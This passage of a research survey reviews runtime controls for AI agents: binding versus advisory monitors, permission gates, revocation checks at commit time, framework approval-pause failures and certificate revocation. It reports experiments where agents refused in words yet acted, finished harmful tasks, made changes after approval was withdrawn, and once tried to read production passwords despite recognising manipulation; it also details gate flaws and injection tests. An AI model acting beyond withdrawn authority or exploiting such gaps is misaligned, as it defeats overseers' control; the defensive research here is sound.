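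### Warnings from the agent itself

An agent's own judgement can also act as a flag. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks in which each screen looks harmless but the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session. One page shows that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

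When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, models that reasoned first answered "stop" for 90–97% of the dangerous tasks. When the same models carried out the tasks as agents, they completed 18–51% of the dangerous actions, and they had answered "stop" for 81–89% of the ones they completed.

Zhou and colleagues also paused one model at the final confirmation page and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The question came at the right moment, just before the action took effect, but the model's answer did not control the confirmation button. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did far better, taking harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five set-ups achieved this partly by doing less overall, as they finished only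 24–66% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

Models can also refuse a request in words but still act on it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that in some cases models made the unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

Putting the rules in the agent's prompt reduced violations in some tests but increased them in another. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), it reduced violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky runs. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of AI assistance with security incidents, the same policy text lowered the share of runs with violations from 54% to 47% for one GPT model but raised it from 36% to 87% for a Claude model. A separate program that checked the finished plans removed 466 actions that needed approval, and no run covered less of its task than a human analyst's plan did.

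Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared logging with blocking. They asked six models for data that the models' rules prohibited, and ran each request with no monitoring, with logging only, and with a gate that blocked forbidden calls. Logging had no detectable effect on how often the models tried forbidden calls, as one would expect, because the models couldn't tell that it was on. Blocking had no detectable effect on attempts either, though the experiment could have missed one smaller than about 10 percentage points. But blocking reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that reduction came from a filter that removed personal data from the tools' replies.

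Like the hard gate in Choi and colleagues' much smaller test, the gate worked without changing what the models attempted. Its rules also matched 3.8% of runs on permitted requests, and 14.2% of such runs for DeepSeek V3.2.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a request as manipulation but still tried to read four production passwords and keys. It wrote that the tools' own access controls would handle the matter. The gate was on and refused the attempts, but with logging only, the model would have received all four.

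### Permission for a tool and permission for a particular call

The purchasing agent needs permission to use the payment tool, but that permission doesn't determine whether it may pay €4,000 to an account number it found on a web page. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether agent frameworks check the specific payment as well as access to the tool.

He inspected specific versions of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, and can reject a badly formed call, such as one with text where a number belongs. By default, none of them checks the values in a call, such as the recipient's account, against a policy that rejects anything not explicitly allowed, but developers can add such a check. The inspection didn't cover checks that Stripe may run on its own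 servers.

To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out against a simulated payment service. He then sent the identical call through his own gate, ScopeGate, which refused it because the new account wasn't on the merchant's approved list. ScopeGate makes these checks in order:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
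2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
3. Any payment must be a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. An action with outside effects must carry a trusted code that prevents it from running twice, if the policy requires one.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

In an early version, the payment check accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") because it refused an amount only if it was greater than the limit. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The current version accepts an amount only if it is within the range.

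ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten permitted calls in a test for false alarms. Ten is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a gate that refused a quarter of permitted calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic also designed both the gate and the tests. The refusal of the payout call is more persuasive than these test results, because anyone can see from the rule why the gate refused it.

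ScopeGate doesn't check risk status. If the analyst rated the purchasing agent high-risk at 10:00, the gate would still allow a payment to an approved supplier within the limit. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that an attacker can't change it partway through. If a company put the risk rating in that policy, a new rating wouldn't take effect until the conversation ended. It would be better for the gate to read the rating separately at every call.

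### When a binding flag stops legitimate work

Many monitors have to judge something less clear than whether an account number is on a list. Some estimate what influenced the agent's action. If outside text had more influence than the user's request, the action looks like an attack.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a tool. The number has to influence the payment, but the user still chose Alice as the recipient.

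The researchers built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary value changed. When the value came from a legitimate tool instead of the user, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

A company that used this score would have to choose a threshold for blocking actions. Thresholds that avoided every false alarm missed 36 of 48 unauthorised actions (75.0%) with one scoring model and 30 of 48 (62.5%) with the other. A stricter threshold for the first model caught 75.0% of unauthorised actions but also flagged 62.5% of authorised ones. The cases were built to isolate this weakness, so they don't show how often it would affect ordinary work.

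Making an agent act on such a flag can prevent attacks but also reduce the number of tasks it completes. In a test with 200 inputs, turning on AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to influential text, reduced attack success from 16% to 0% and task completion from 60% to 28%. It prevented 32 attacks, but the agent completed 64 fewer tasks, or two for each attack prevented. A company might accept that for payments but probably not for looking up prices.

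Another monitor, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its detailed review was stricter on unauthorised actions, blocking 85% of those it examined, compared with 66% of authorised ones. But a call that exactly matches a reference call can skip that review, and 57.5% of unauthorised calls did, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones.

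AttriGuard performed better when Ahad and colleagues let the agents continue after a block. On 14 tasks with conflicting text from outside, the unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the monitor and 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do what the user had authorised after 12 of 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine mistaken ones.

The tested version also had a fault that made its gate skip the usual check on the next group of tool calls after certain blocks. Of 168 privileged calls, 18 went through unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised result. A company that tests only whether a gate blocks a bad call would miss this fault, because it affects the calls that come after the block.

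### Better detection or better enforcement

Raising the enforcement probability prevents more attacks, but it also stops more legitimate work. If f is the false-alarm rate, then

legitimate runs stopped = f × p_e

Suppose the invented company has 1,000 agent runs a week and 20 of them are under attack. The table uses Wang's base success rate of 0.483 and assumes that a binding flag always stops the run. The 90% and 100% detection rates and the 20% false-alarm rate are invented.

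| Flag | Detection | False alarms | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 78% | 1.6% | 9.7 | 0 |
| Advisory | 100% | 1.6% | 9.7 | 0 |
| Binding | 78% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 16 |
| Binding | 90% | 1.6% | 1.0 | 16 |
| Binding | 78% | 20% | 2.1 | 196 |

Wang argues that improving detectors before binding their flags is the wrong order. The table supports this as far as preventing attacks is concerned, since perfect detection prevents none while the flag is advisory, and binding the existing flag prevents about 7.5 a week. In the last row, however, the company would stop 196 legitimate runs to prevent the same number of attacks, and staff would soon want the gate switched off. Such a company should reduce false alarms before binding the flag, and it can measure them while the flag is still advisory.

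Once the flag is binding, much depends on the quality of the reviewer. Wang tested ten open-weight models as reviewers. Gemma-3-12B missed 12–16% of harmful plans, while the much larger R1-Llama-70B missed 96–99%, so making its flag binding would achieve almost nothing. Wang also let an attacker try eight versions of each attack, and 56–60% of the attacks got past the most effective of four binding defences.

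A gate such as ScopeGate avoids much of this trade-off because it needs only a list of approved accounts and a limit, and doesn't have to detect an attack. But it can't stop the purchasing agent from ordering 500 unnecessary chairs from an approved supplier at a price below the limit. For orders like that, the company still depends on a detector and has to decide how many legitimate orders it is willing to hold up.

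## Experiments on withdrawing an agent's authority during a task

A gate that judges an order only by its content would let through a routine order for printer paper, even if the manager had a minute earlier withdrawn the agent's authority to buy anything. Three preprints from 2026 tested failures like this, in which the action is ordinary but the permission for it has ended. They cover permissions that outlast the subtask that needed them, approvals that an owner withdraws after the agent has read them, and actions that go ahead even though a person has paused or cancelled the agent's run.

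### Permissions that end with a subtask

Coding agents often receive access for a whole task when they need some of it for only one step. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested PORTICO, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and removes the temporary access when the step ends. Before each task, a person writes a contract that lists the agent's initial access, the extra access it may request, the events that end the extra access, and anything the agent may never touch.

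In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to the API file and carry it through to the serialization file. The contract lets the agent request the serialization file but forbids it to read some packaging notes.

| Step | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the task | Gives access to the API file, its test and the test command |
| 1 | Tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses |
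| 2 | Requests the serialization file | Grants the request and issues handles |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Allows both |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant |
| 5 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses, because the handle is stale |

Handle g0001:r1 lets the agent read and edit the serialization file, and g0001:r2 lets it read that file's tests. For each handle, PORTICO records the task, file, permitted operation and grant. Closing the grant removes the handles from the agent's list of options. The agent may still remember "g0001:r1", but PORTICO looks it up at every use and finds that the grant has ended, whereas a self-contained OAuth token would still work.

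PORTICO ends a grant only on evidence that the agent can't write itself, such as a test result from a process PORTICO launched, a change of phase in the workflow system, or a revocation by an authenticated person. The agent's statement that a subtask is complete doesn't end the grant. A company could treat a high risk rating as an authenticated revocation, but in the main comparison the grants ended because a subtask had finished.

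For that comparison, Santos-Grueiro used a second system that was identical except that its grants stayed open until the end of the task. It started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same turns. The agent completed all ten runs under both systems. When it tried to read a file again after the subtask had ended, PORTICO blocked the attempt in all ten runs and the comparison system allowed it in all ten.

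In a second test, fixed scripts used a handle once, waited for the grant to close and then tried to write with the same handle. The forbidden write succeeded in 0 of 6 cases with PORTICO and in 6 of 6 with the comparison system. The results were the same when a language model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its old access to change files, alter a code repository or contact a simulated outside server.

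These results were almost certain in advance, because the two systems differed only in whether the old handle stayed valid. They confirm that PORTICO follows its design even when a model acts on a hostile instruction, but they do not show how often agents reuse old access in ordinary work.

The drop in completed tasks is more informative. Agents completed 161 of 185 runs of controlled coding tasks with PORTICO, and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. When they couldn't request any extra access, they completed only 21%. In supplementary tests on real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed access too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask again. No PORTICO run broke its contract, but the same contract determined both what PORTICO enforced and what the scorer counted as a violation.

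PORTICO also hides options that the agent can't currently use, on the theory that the agent will then waste less effort trying to use them. The evidence for this is mixed. In 20 runs with these options hidden, agents made 67 blocked attempts, compared with 84 when the options stayed visible. In another set of tasks, they made 48 blocked attempts with the options hidden and 39 with them visible. No forbidden action took effect in either case, so refusing stale handles was enough to prevent such actions without hiding options.

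### An approval withdrawn after the agent has read it

The contract's author can anticipate when a subtask will end, but an owner may withdraw an approval at any moment, including just after the agent has checked it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) begins with an agent that reads an approval, prepares to install a new version of some software, and then loses the approval. The software and the target machine haven't changed, so a service that checks only for changes to them installs the new version anyway.

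The paper collects 17 security advisories (vendor notices about fixed flaws) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, one version of OpenClaw showed the user a command without some of its arguments, then ran the full command.

In the other five advisories, OpenClaw kept honoring an approval after something had changed. For instance, it would run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. The advisory closest to a change in risk status concerned an action that was already in a queue when the owner tightened the policy. OpenClaw carried it out under the old approval.

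Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection rules excluded several other kinds of flaw, so the numbers don't indicate how common these failures are. The advisories do show that the failures were present in products people were using. Each fix checks one fact, such as whether the script still matches the approved version, so it doesn't protect against a change in another.

Santos-Grueiro also inspected recent versions of agent frameworks. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands toolkit run an approved call without checking the approval again. OpenAI's Agents SDK does look up the decision when it runs the call, and ties the decision to that call and its arguments.

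Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts after losing permission. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the researcher withdrew the agent's permission just as it was about to make its first change to an account. Four of the five models made the change anyway in every run (12 in total), and the official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

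### Whether a notice stops the agent

If the agent doesn't know that its approval has ended, the simplest remedy is to tell it. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services. The instructions allowed each model to make a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the arrangement, the agent got no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each model did every task with two different changes, for 36 runs per arrangement.

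The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change. The service itself didn't check authority in these runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
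| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests as possible cyber misuse. The remaining runs aren't a random sample because the refusals varied by task.

The experiment's design partly explains the results in the first column. If an owner withdraws an approval and nothing reveals it, even a careful agent that finishes the task will do so without authority. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the agent's ordinary tools for reading and waiting, and each of the four models with complete results still finished between 8 and 13 of those 14 runs with an unauthorised change.

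A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. Sonnet obeyed every notice it received, so its problem with the status tool was failing to check it often enough.

Notices can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, the model sent the change together with the request to prepare it, before a notice could reach the model. In a separate test with LangChain, the owner changed something after the agent had requested a write but before LangChain carried it out. All 28 such writes went through without authority. The agent had no turn between the owner's change and the write, so even a model that obeyed every notice would have failed.

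A more artificial test shows that obeying warnings isn't always a sign of good judgement. The models saw a record that was explicitly marked if it was no longer valid, and had to either commit the action or abort it. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 marked actions, while GPT-5.6 committed only 4. But GPT-5.6 also aborted all 54 harmless actions, because the test didn't let it check them again.

### Revocation before an agent publishes code

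A longer test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix one of two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test the fix, record it and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet each did four such runs against a service that checked the state of the code but not the approval. The service applied all twelve production writes even though their approval had been revoked. The code passed its tests every time, so the test results alone would not have revealed the problem. When the service also checked the approval as it published, it applied none of the writes whose approval had been revoked, and it still accepted all twelve writes in runs without a revocation.

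After the refusal, the agents published to a separately approved staging area (a place to test software before release) in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this doesn't show that agents would have found an alternative themselves. No agent checked the approval's status before first trying to publish.

The Qwen and Gemma runs provide little evidence about whether agents respect a revocation, because the agents rarely got as far as publishing. They published in only 2 of 32 runs, mostly because they ran into errors or reached the limit on requests.

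### Checking at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. A service may apply a change only if at least one complete and current approval covers exactly that change at that moment. The check and the change must form one indivisible operation, because otherwise the owner could revoke the approval after the check but before the change.

An experiment with separate approval and ticket services compared several weaker checks. In each of its 300 runs, an agent prepared an update to a ticket. The ticket stayed the same, and only the approval changed.

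| Check | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Update applied | Update applied |
| Ticket's version number, at the write | Update applied | Update applied |
| Approval and ticket, just before the write | Update refused | Update applied |
| Single-use reservation, consumed by the write | Update refused | Update refused |

A careful engineer might first build the design in the third row, which leaves a gap of perhaps a few milliseconds. An agent is unlikely to act during that gap by accident, but an attacker who can delay the write may be able to lengthen it.

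If one service holds both the approval and the ticket, it can lock both while it checks the approval and writes to the ticket. If separate services hold them, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a permission for this exact change that works once and expires soon. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it writes.

A reservation can outlive a revocation that comes after its issue. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, then

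latest possible use = time of issue + τ + 2ε

In the invented company, a ten-second reservation issued at 09:59:58 could still be used to pay an invoice at 10:00:07, seven seconds after the analyst's flag. This is a smaller version of the "remaining credential life" term in the exposure window. As with credentials, a shorter reservation gives better protection but may expire before legitimate work can use it. When one client program sent sixteen requests at once, almost none finished within a tenth of a second. With a separate process for each request, about 96% did, provided the requests had different targets.

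CommitGate, the paper's implementation of the rule, adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro compared it with simpler code that made the same checks. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and on average less than one millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. A company that doesn't check approvals today would also have to add part of that path. For an agent that makes a call every three seconds, even the full 57 milliseconds would be less than 2% of the time between calls.

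Strict approval checks sometimes block legitimate work too. In one LangChain test, a person approved two updates to the same ticket while it was at version 7. The first update moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched, and the protected service refused the second update. This happened with all five models, although nobody had withdrawn any authority. A less strict policy could tie an approval to the fields that matter instead of the whole ticket, but whoever writes it would have to know which fields those are.

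### How two invalid approvals can look like one valid approval

A service can check every fact at the right moment and still make the wrong decision if it combines facts from different approvals. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live.

| | Is the approval live? | Is it for the current version? | Does it authorise the change? |
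|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it is for version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes | No |
| Both, with each fact checked separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 | The gate wrongly accepts |

Both "yes" answers in the last row are true, and nobody has forged anything. The error is in the order of the logic:

wrong: for every condition, there is some approval that meets it

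right: there is some approval that meets every condition

CommitGate avoids the error by requiring every signed fact to include the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and by rejecting any combination of facts with different identifiers. Santos-Grueiro verified this reasoning in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the services issue only true facts and never reuse an identifier. If the approval service wrongly labelled approval 3 as an approval for version 8, CommitGate would accept it.

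In the paper, this error appeared only in cases built to produce it, and none of the 17 advisories is an example. But a company that adds risk status to its gate could easily introduce the error. Suppose the payment agent works for both the purchasing agent, which has a live approval but a high risk rating, and the stock agent, which has a low rating but an expired approval. A gate that checks whether any live approval exists, and then whether any agent behind the request has a low rating, would let the payment through.

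### Actions that finish during a pause

The checks so far concern the service that receives the agent's request. Agent frameworks also have their own controls, with which a person can approve an action in advance, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls stop actions from taking effect. The tests covered six frameworks and four clauses that users would reasonably expect to hold:

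- B1: while a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- B2: an action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
- B3: when a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- B4: once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally promise any of this. Khan inferred the clauses from the controls' names, the documentation and the guidance for developers. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model and recorded exactly when each action took effect.

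| Framework | Action ran during an approval pause (B1, B2) | Action ran twice after resuming (B3) | Action finished after cancellation (B4) | Action finished after a timeout (B4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No advance approval to test | No result | Yes | No, but see below |
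| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline and the time limit didn't stop the action. The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks involved tools that ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Khan also tried an interruptible tool in three of these frameworks, and it stopped cleanly in all three. Developers may not know whether a tool they have written can be interrupted.

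The first column has a simple cause. To save time, these frameworks run several actions in the same step. Suppose the purchasing agent's program asks the manager for approval on one branch and sends an order to a supplier on another:

1. The framework starts both branches.
2. The approval branch pauses and waits for the manager.
3. The other branch sends the order.
4. The step ends, and only then can the manager's answer reach the program.
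5. The manager clicks "reject", but the supplier already has the order.

A faster manager wouldn't help, because the order goes out before the program can receive any answer.

Khan located the fault by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval went ahead during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed behind the approval did, nor did any of the 331 on other branches due in later steps. The approval therefore stops actions that have to pass through it but not others in the same step, which a developer may wrongly assume the pause also covers.

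In a further test, four language models each ran three tasks 100 times. Whenever a model requested a risky action together with a harmless one, such as a lookup, the test program ran a LangGraph workflow with the approval step on one branch and the risky action on another. The risky action took effect while the workflow was paused for approval in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Actions that took effect during the pause |
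|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model made such a combined request, the action inevitably got through because the workflow always placed the risky action beside the approval. The 215 therefore measures how often the models combined the two kinds of request. Khan also chose these three tasks from a set of ten because they tended to produce the combination.

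The pattern was nearly absent from ordinary benchmark episodes. In 431 τ-bench turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and a Claude model made 71 groups of requests that included a consequential action, and none of these groups also contained a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information before acting. GPT-4o did put two consequential actions in the same group 9 times out of 52, which is arguably worse, because approving one shouldn't release the other.

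Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend as much on the task as on the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that required two separate actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two consequential changes. A company whose agents do that kind of work can't rely on the models' tendency to act one step at a time.

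Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 reports of related failures in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. The failures include repeated actions and runs that continued after cancellation. Five reports concern approvals on parallel branches, but none of the 13 describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding, a failure that is well established in laboratory experiments.

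### A gate outside the framework

Each framework could repair its own scheduling, but a company would then depend on every framework it uses, and on every later version. Khan instead built SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must consult before it acts. A tool submits the identity of the run, a name for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these rules in order:

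1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still start a tool at the wrong moment, but the tool then waits at the gate. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause. In τ-bench episodes, SoundGate added about one millisecond to each write and refused no legitimate writes. A tool that can't reach the gate must not act, so a gate failure stops work instead of letting every action through.

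The gate's logic is small enough to check thoroughly. Khan verified a mathematical model of it, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million operations and found no difference. Testing and verification exposed two faults in earlier versions. One fault let the gate release an action that was waiting for approval if the tool resubmitted it marked as not needing approval.

SoundGate no longer has that fault, but it still relies on the tool's first description of an action. If a developer marks payments as not needing approval, SoundGate releases them immediately.

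All of this depends on complete mediation, the condition Anderson set for a reference monitor. If a developer forgets to connect a payment tool to SoundGate, the tool makes payments that SoundGate never checks, and nobody notices an error. In Khan's stronger arrangement, the operating system blocks every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to make a payment, and someone will probably investigate. Blocking the network doesn't cover files or memory that the tool shares with other programs, so those need separate restrictions.

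The invented company could use SoundGate for a risk flag by having its risk register cancel the purchasing agent's run at 10:00. Later submissions from that run would fail, including those from a thread that had kept working. The cancellation applies only to that run, so the company would also have to cancel the agent's other runs and prevent it from starting new ones, which SoundGate would treat as unrelated. An order released at 09:59 would still go ahead because SoundGate can't recall it. SoundGate also doesn't look for work already waiting at a supplier, which a claim of root-scoped quiescence would have to cover.

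### Telling the agent and refusing the action

Notices nearly eliminated unauthorised changes by three of the five models, but were less effective with the other two and couldn't stop a change once the agent had sent its request. Refusal at the commit point worked with every model in all three papers, provided that nothing bypassed the check, because the result didn't depend on how the model behaved. If a company can implement only one of these measures for an agent that makes payments, it should choose refusal.

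A notice alongside a refusal might still help the agent find a permitted alternative sooner, but there is little evidence that it does. In the OpenHands tests with the protected service, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet published to staging in 12 of 12 runs after a visible revocation and in 11 of 12 after a silent one.

The main experiments start with a revocation, which happens when a subtask closes, an owner withdraws an approval, or someone cancels a run. In the invented company, the analyst only changes a rating, and another program has to revoke permissions based on the new rating. Until it does, even a perfect check at the commit point will enforce the old permissions.

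The evidence also comes from few people. Santos-Grueiro wrote the papers on PORTICO and commit-time authorisation, Khan alone wrote the third, and each tested systems of their own design. Santos-Grueiro reports one outside attempt to rebuild the commit-time check, by Shu, who was presenting a rival design called BSC-R. Shu's version let through invalid changes in 44.5% of cases on a set of attacks written for another system. Santos-Grueiro objects that Shu's version used a different policy and a different final write, and that the attacks also tested requirements that commit-time authorisation doesn't include. Those differences are large enough that the result is weak evidence about the original check, and it doesn't count as a successful replication either.

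On a narrower point, Khan reported that LangGraph can repeat an action if it crashes while saving its progress, and several other developers reproduced the fault on different machines. Maintainers and other contributors have proposed three fixes. The advisories show that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code fixed the 17 flaws on Santos-Grueiro's list. LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged that the framework doesn't properly handle several pending approvals at once. Their issue about this was still open in July 2026, with the label "enhancement".

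## Measurements of how long revoked access survives

An administrator who deletes a key may see the deletion confirmed at once while some of the provider's servers still accept the key. An outsider can measure this delay by creating a key, deleting it and then using it repeatedly until it stops working. Few people have published such tests, so for most systems the only figure is the one in the provider's documentation. Providers often qualify these figures with "typically" or "or longer", and the real delay may differ.

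### Web certificates in 2015

Web certificates have the longest record of such measurements. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires or browsers stop accepting it. The bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate. A browser can learn of the revocation by downloading the authority's certificate revocation list (CRL) or by checking that one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

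*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) studied how website administrators, certificate authorities and browsers handle revocation. Liu and colleagues used 74 internet scans from October 2013 to March 2015, which contained about 5.1 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. They also downloaded the revocation lists daily for the last six months of that period. By the end, authorities had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that could expose a server's private key. Another 4,384 certificates gave no address for checking their status, so nobody could revoke them effectively.

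Most servers had stopped presenting their revoked certificates. Under 1% of the certificates still in use were revoked (the paper's abstract gives 8%, but its own results contradict that). Administrators had probably revoked these certificates and forgotten to replace them on every machine.

Administrators were also slow to revoke certificates. According to earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate because of Heartbleed had done so a month after the bug was announced.

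A thief will keep using a stolen certificate after it is revoked, so its owner depends on browsers to reject it. The researchers ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that no mobile browser checked for revocation. On a phone in 2015, a revoked certificate therefore kept working until it expired. Desktop Chrome looked up the revocation status of a site's own certificate only if it was an "extended validation" certificate, which requires stricter identity checks. Google also sent Chrome a list of revoked certificates, but it covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

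A browser that checked a revocation list had to download the list before it could finish connecting. The list for the median certificate was 51 KB, and the largest list was 76 MB. An OCSP query was much smaller but still delayed the connection, and it revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Servers could avoid both problems by fetching the OCSP response themselves and attaching it to the certificate, but only about 3% of certificates came exclusively from servers that supported this.

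### When the status service doesn't answer

If a browser requests a certificate's status and gets no reply, the certificate standard defines the status as "undetermined" but doesn't specify whether the browser should connect. Most browsers connected anyway, which engineers call soft failure. In the 2015 tests, only Internet Explorer 11 refused a site's certificate when it couldn't obtain the status. Internet Explorer 10 showed a warning.

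With soft failure, a revocation check protects the user only while the browser can reach the status service. Someone who controls the local network can block that service, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Browser makers allowed this because refusing to connect would make every website depend on its certificate authority's servers staying online. Liu and colleagues preferred that browsers refuse to connect, partly because this would pressure authorities with unreliable services.

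The invented company has the same choice if its payment gate loses contact with the risk register. *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a gate that rejected every request in 1,000 simulated network failures once its stored revocation data had expired. The data expired after five seconds, so any network failure longer than that would also stop legitimate payments.

### Certificates in 2026

*Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation* (Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, 2016) called OCSP the most common way to distribute revocations quickly. Much of the industry has since abandoned it. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory from March 2024. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly to protect users' privacy. Firefox stopped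 using OCSP for ordinary website certificates the same month.

Firefox instead keeps revocation data on the user's computer, using a system called CRLite that Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed in 2017. CRLite stores the data in Bloom filters, compact records that identify every revoked certificate but sometimes mark others as revoked by mistake. Public logs list nearly every web certificate, so the designers can test them all in advance and find the mistakes. A second filter corrects the first one's mistakes, a third corrects the second's, and so on until none remain.

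Mozilla turned on CRLite for desktop Firefox users in April 2025, with downloads of about 300 KB a day. Because the browser checks its own copy of the revocation data, nobody can defeat the check by blocking a status service during the connection, and the authority doesn't learn which site the user is visiting. The copy is always somewhat out of date, because the Forum's rules give an authority up to 24 hours after a revocation to publish a new list, and Mozilla must then build the update and the browser download it.

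CRLite doesn't help an AI agent that connects through ordinary program code. Python's standard library, for example, doesn't check revocation lists unless a developer configures it to. If a thief stole a supplier's private key, a purchasing agent could keep sending orders to an impostor's server after the supplier had revoked its certificate.

The industry is also making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025, the Forum voted to cut their maximum life from 398 days to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and no browser checks for revocation, the certificate will work for another 100 days on average under the current 200-day limit, and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

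### Revoking well or expiring soon

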